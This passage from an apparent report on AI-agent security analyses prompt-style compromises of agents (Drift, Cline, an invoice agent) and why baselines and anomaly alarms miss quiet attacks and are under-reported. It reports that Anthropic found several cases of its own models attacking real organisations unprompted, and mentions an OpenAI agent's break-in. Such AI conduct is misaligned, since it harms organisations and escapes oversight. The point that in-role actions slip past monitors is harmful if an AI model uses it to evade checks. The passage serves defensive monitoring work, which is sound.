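These cases suggest that a baseline is likely to reveal a compromise when the attack requires actions far outside the agent's job. The Drift attacker needed such actions from a chatbot to get everything in the account, and whoever attacked Cline needed them from a sorting agent to help break into another system. The attacks on Claude Cowork and the email agent needed only actions those agents perform every day, and the same is true of the altered invoice case.

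### Why the record is biased

Incident reports omit undiscovered attacks, and even organisations with excellent records can overlook serious incidents for months. After OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar conduct. It found three cases in which its models had attacked real organisations without any outsider's involvement. According to PBS, the earliest dated from April, about three months before the search.

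That search also missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August in a set of records the search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. The Record reports that AISI has begun to scan about 40,000 older test runs. These organisations had kept full transcripts and had a strong reason to look. A company whose logs contain only tool names could not do the same kind of search.

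Conspicuous attacks are also more likely to become public than quiet ones. Drift's attackers stole from hundreds of companies through one supplier, so Salesforce and Salesloft could warn Cloudflare about a theft it had not noticed. A company that pays one altered invoice may have no fellow victims to warn it. Suppose 60 of 100 compromises are conspicuous and 40 are quiet, and that half of the conspicuous ones but only 5% of the quiet ones become public. The public record would then contain 30 conspicuous cases and two quiet ones. Anyone who judged baselines by that record would overestimate them, because baselines catch conspicuous attacks most easily.

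Successful alarms create a bias in the opposite direction. If a monitor had stopped the export from Cloudflare's account, the company would have had no stolen data to report to its customers and might never have published a timeline. Suppose that alarms stop 50 of 100 attacks early, and that companies publish 2% of the stopped attacks and 40% of the rest. The public record would contain one early alarm and 20 failures, so alarms would appear to stop about 5% of attacks instead of half.

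Vendors correct for this a little by publishing their successes, but they have no similar reason to publish their misses. Darktrace's account of two alerts, for example, shows that such alarms happen but not how often a compromise triggers no alarm.

Published reports often omit the first sign as well. Cline's post-mortem leaves out how the company learned of the false release, and Larsen and colleagues do not explain what first made anyone suspect the Drift tokens. An anomaly alarm at Salesforce or Salesloft could therefore have started the response. Victims could settle this by stating what the first signal was, when it arrived, and whether any earlier alarm had gone unread.

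An operator can reduce the uncertainty about its own agents by reviewing their past activity, as Anthropic and AISI did. The invoice agent's owner could compare every account the agent has ever paid with the details each supplier confirms by phone. With 40 suppliers, this would take a day or two and would reveal any altered invoice that nobody noticed at the time.
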